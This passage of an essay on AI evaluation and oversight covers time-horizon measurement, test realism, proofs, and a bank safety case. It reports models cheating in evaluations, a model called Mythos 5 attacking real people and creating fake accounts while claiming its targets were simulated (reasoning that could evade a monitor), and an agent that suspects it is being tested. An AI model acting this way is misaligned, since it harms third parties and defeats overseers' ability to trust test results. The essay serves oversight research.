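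Evaluators thus face a trade-off between safety and realism. Live internet access makes a test realistic but can expose outsiders to an attack, and AISI no longer enables it by default. A simulation protects outsiders, but a capable model may detect it.

Reading a model's reasoning helps evaluators judge whether a result is genuine. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this for GPT-5, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An automated review of the reasoning suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR further confidence in its results. But Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. In an earlier incident, similar reasoning would probably have kept Anthropic's monitor from flagging the model's actions.

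### When scores no longer separate models

Rules with capability thresholds need a measurement that is accurate near the threshold. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the human working time needed for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on mostly software tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate the longest horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year, so a test that is hard enough now may soon be too easy.

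METR's previous set of tasks had this problem. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a rule had required extra safeguards at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model needed them.

Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate because skilled people have to spend days on them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor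 of 2.3 either way. Overseers can therefore trust the estimated rate of progress more than the estimated horizon of a particular model, although a threshold depends on that horizon.

Equal multiples on this scale also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

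Some abilities that matter for safety have no automatic score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. People had to read the designs and form an opinion, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement.

Test results also depend on the conditions of the test. AISI found in 2026 that measured capability changes when evaluators let an agent use more computing power, and that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that succeeds honestly at a dangerous task has shown that it has the ability, even if its average score is uncertain, but one that fails may only have needed more computing power or better tools. Tests therefore give stronger grounds for imposing safeguards, as with Astra, than for leaving them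 out.

### Oversight that has to see the runs

Some oversight works only if somebody knows that a test or trial run has taken place. Under the AI Act, for example, a developer must notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 calculations. External evaluators need a model they can run, and auditors often work from the records of earlier tests.

Overseers who rely on tests have less to observe when developers need to run fewer of them. If a company could learn from analysis what it now learns from a hundred trial runs, its overseers would have fewer occasions to ask questions and fewer results to inspect.

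So far there is little public evidence of this. Analysis itself takes a lot of computing power, and the recent proofs about compiled software took AI agents weeks. Researchers still compared their machine models with real processors, and chip makers still rely mainly on simulation.

The inference has even less basis for AI models, because training a network involves running it on examples. A developer therefore can't obtain a trained language model without very many runs.

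No public evidence shows anybody developing a large program, a commercial chip or a frontier AI model without trial runs. This is limited reassurance, because companies publish little about how they work. In late 2026 METR had unusually good access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers.

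OpenAI's framework for the EU and Californian rules covers the models the company has released, but it covers models in internal use only when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. An overseer who wants to follow development before release therefore needs other sources of information, whether or not analysis replaces any test runs.

If analysis does replace some tests, overseers can ask for the records it produces. A specification, a checked proof and the counterexamples found along the way can reveal more than a list of passed tests, and an outsider can recheck the proof. Running fewer live trials would also put fewer people at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* concerns agents that acted against real people during a routine evaluation, which a well-contained experiment or a proof would not have allowed.

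### Combining tests and proofs

Tests remain necessary for AI models because only they show how a particular model behaves across many different tasks and reveal behaviour nobody expected. AISI did not set out to learn whether Mythos 5 would create fake accounts, and a proof would have ruled that out only if someone had thought to forbid it.

Proofs are worth adding wherever an overseer can state a precise rule for ordinary software, because a model can't weaken them by behaving differently in a test. A safety case can include both proofs and test results, with an explanation of what each supports.

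Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to maintain its payment software. Its safety case might make four claims:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent can reach only a copy of the software, not live accounts | A proof about the container, and tests of the machine model behind it |
| No change by the agent introduces a memory fault | A new proof for each change |
| The agent doesn't slip harmful changes into its work | Tests of the model, and review of its changes |
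| Staff can stop the agent quickly | Regular drills |

The claim about harmful changes is the weakest, because it depends on the model acting in the bank as it did in the tests. A flawless proof about the container doesn't make that claim more likely to be true, but it does limit what happens if the claim is false, since a harmful change would still have to pass the bank's review before it reached a customer's account. OpenAI's ability to cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order also limits the consequences, and the company can measure the cutoff time in a drill.

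Safety cases warrant caution because the developer usually writes the argument and chooses the evidence, and a long document can hide a weak step. Official assessments of the Boeing 737 MAX also failed, even though the aviation industry has far more experience with such arguments. An independent reviewer can reduce these risks by rerunning the proofs, repeating a sample of the tests and asking what result would have made the developer withdraw a claim.

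The bank also has to revise its argument when the evidence changes. If it learned that its agent had suspected it was being tested in most of its alignment evaluations, the clean results would be much weaker evidence. The bank could then have people review every change, or give the agent only work where the proofs cover the worst outcomes.
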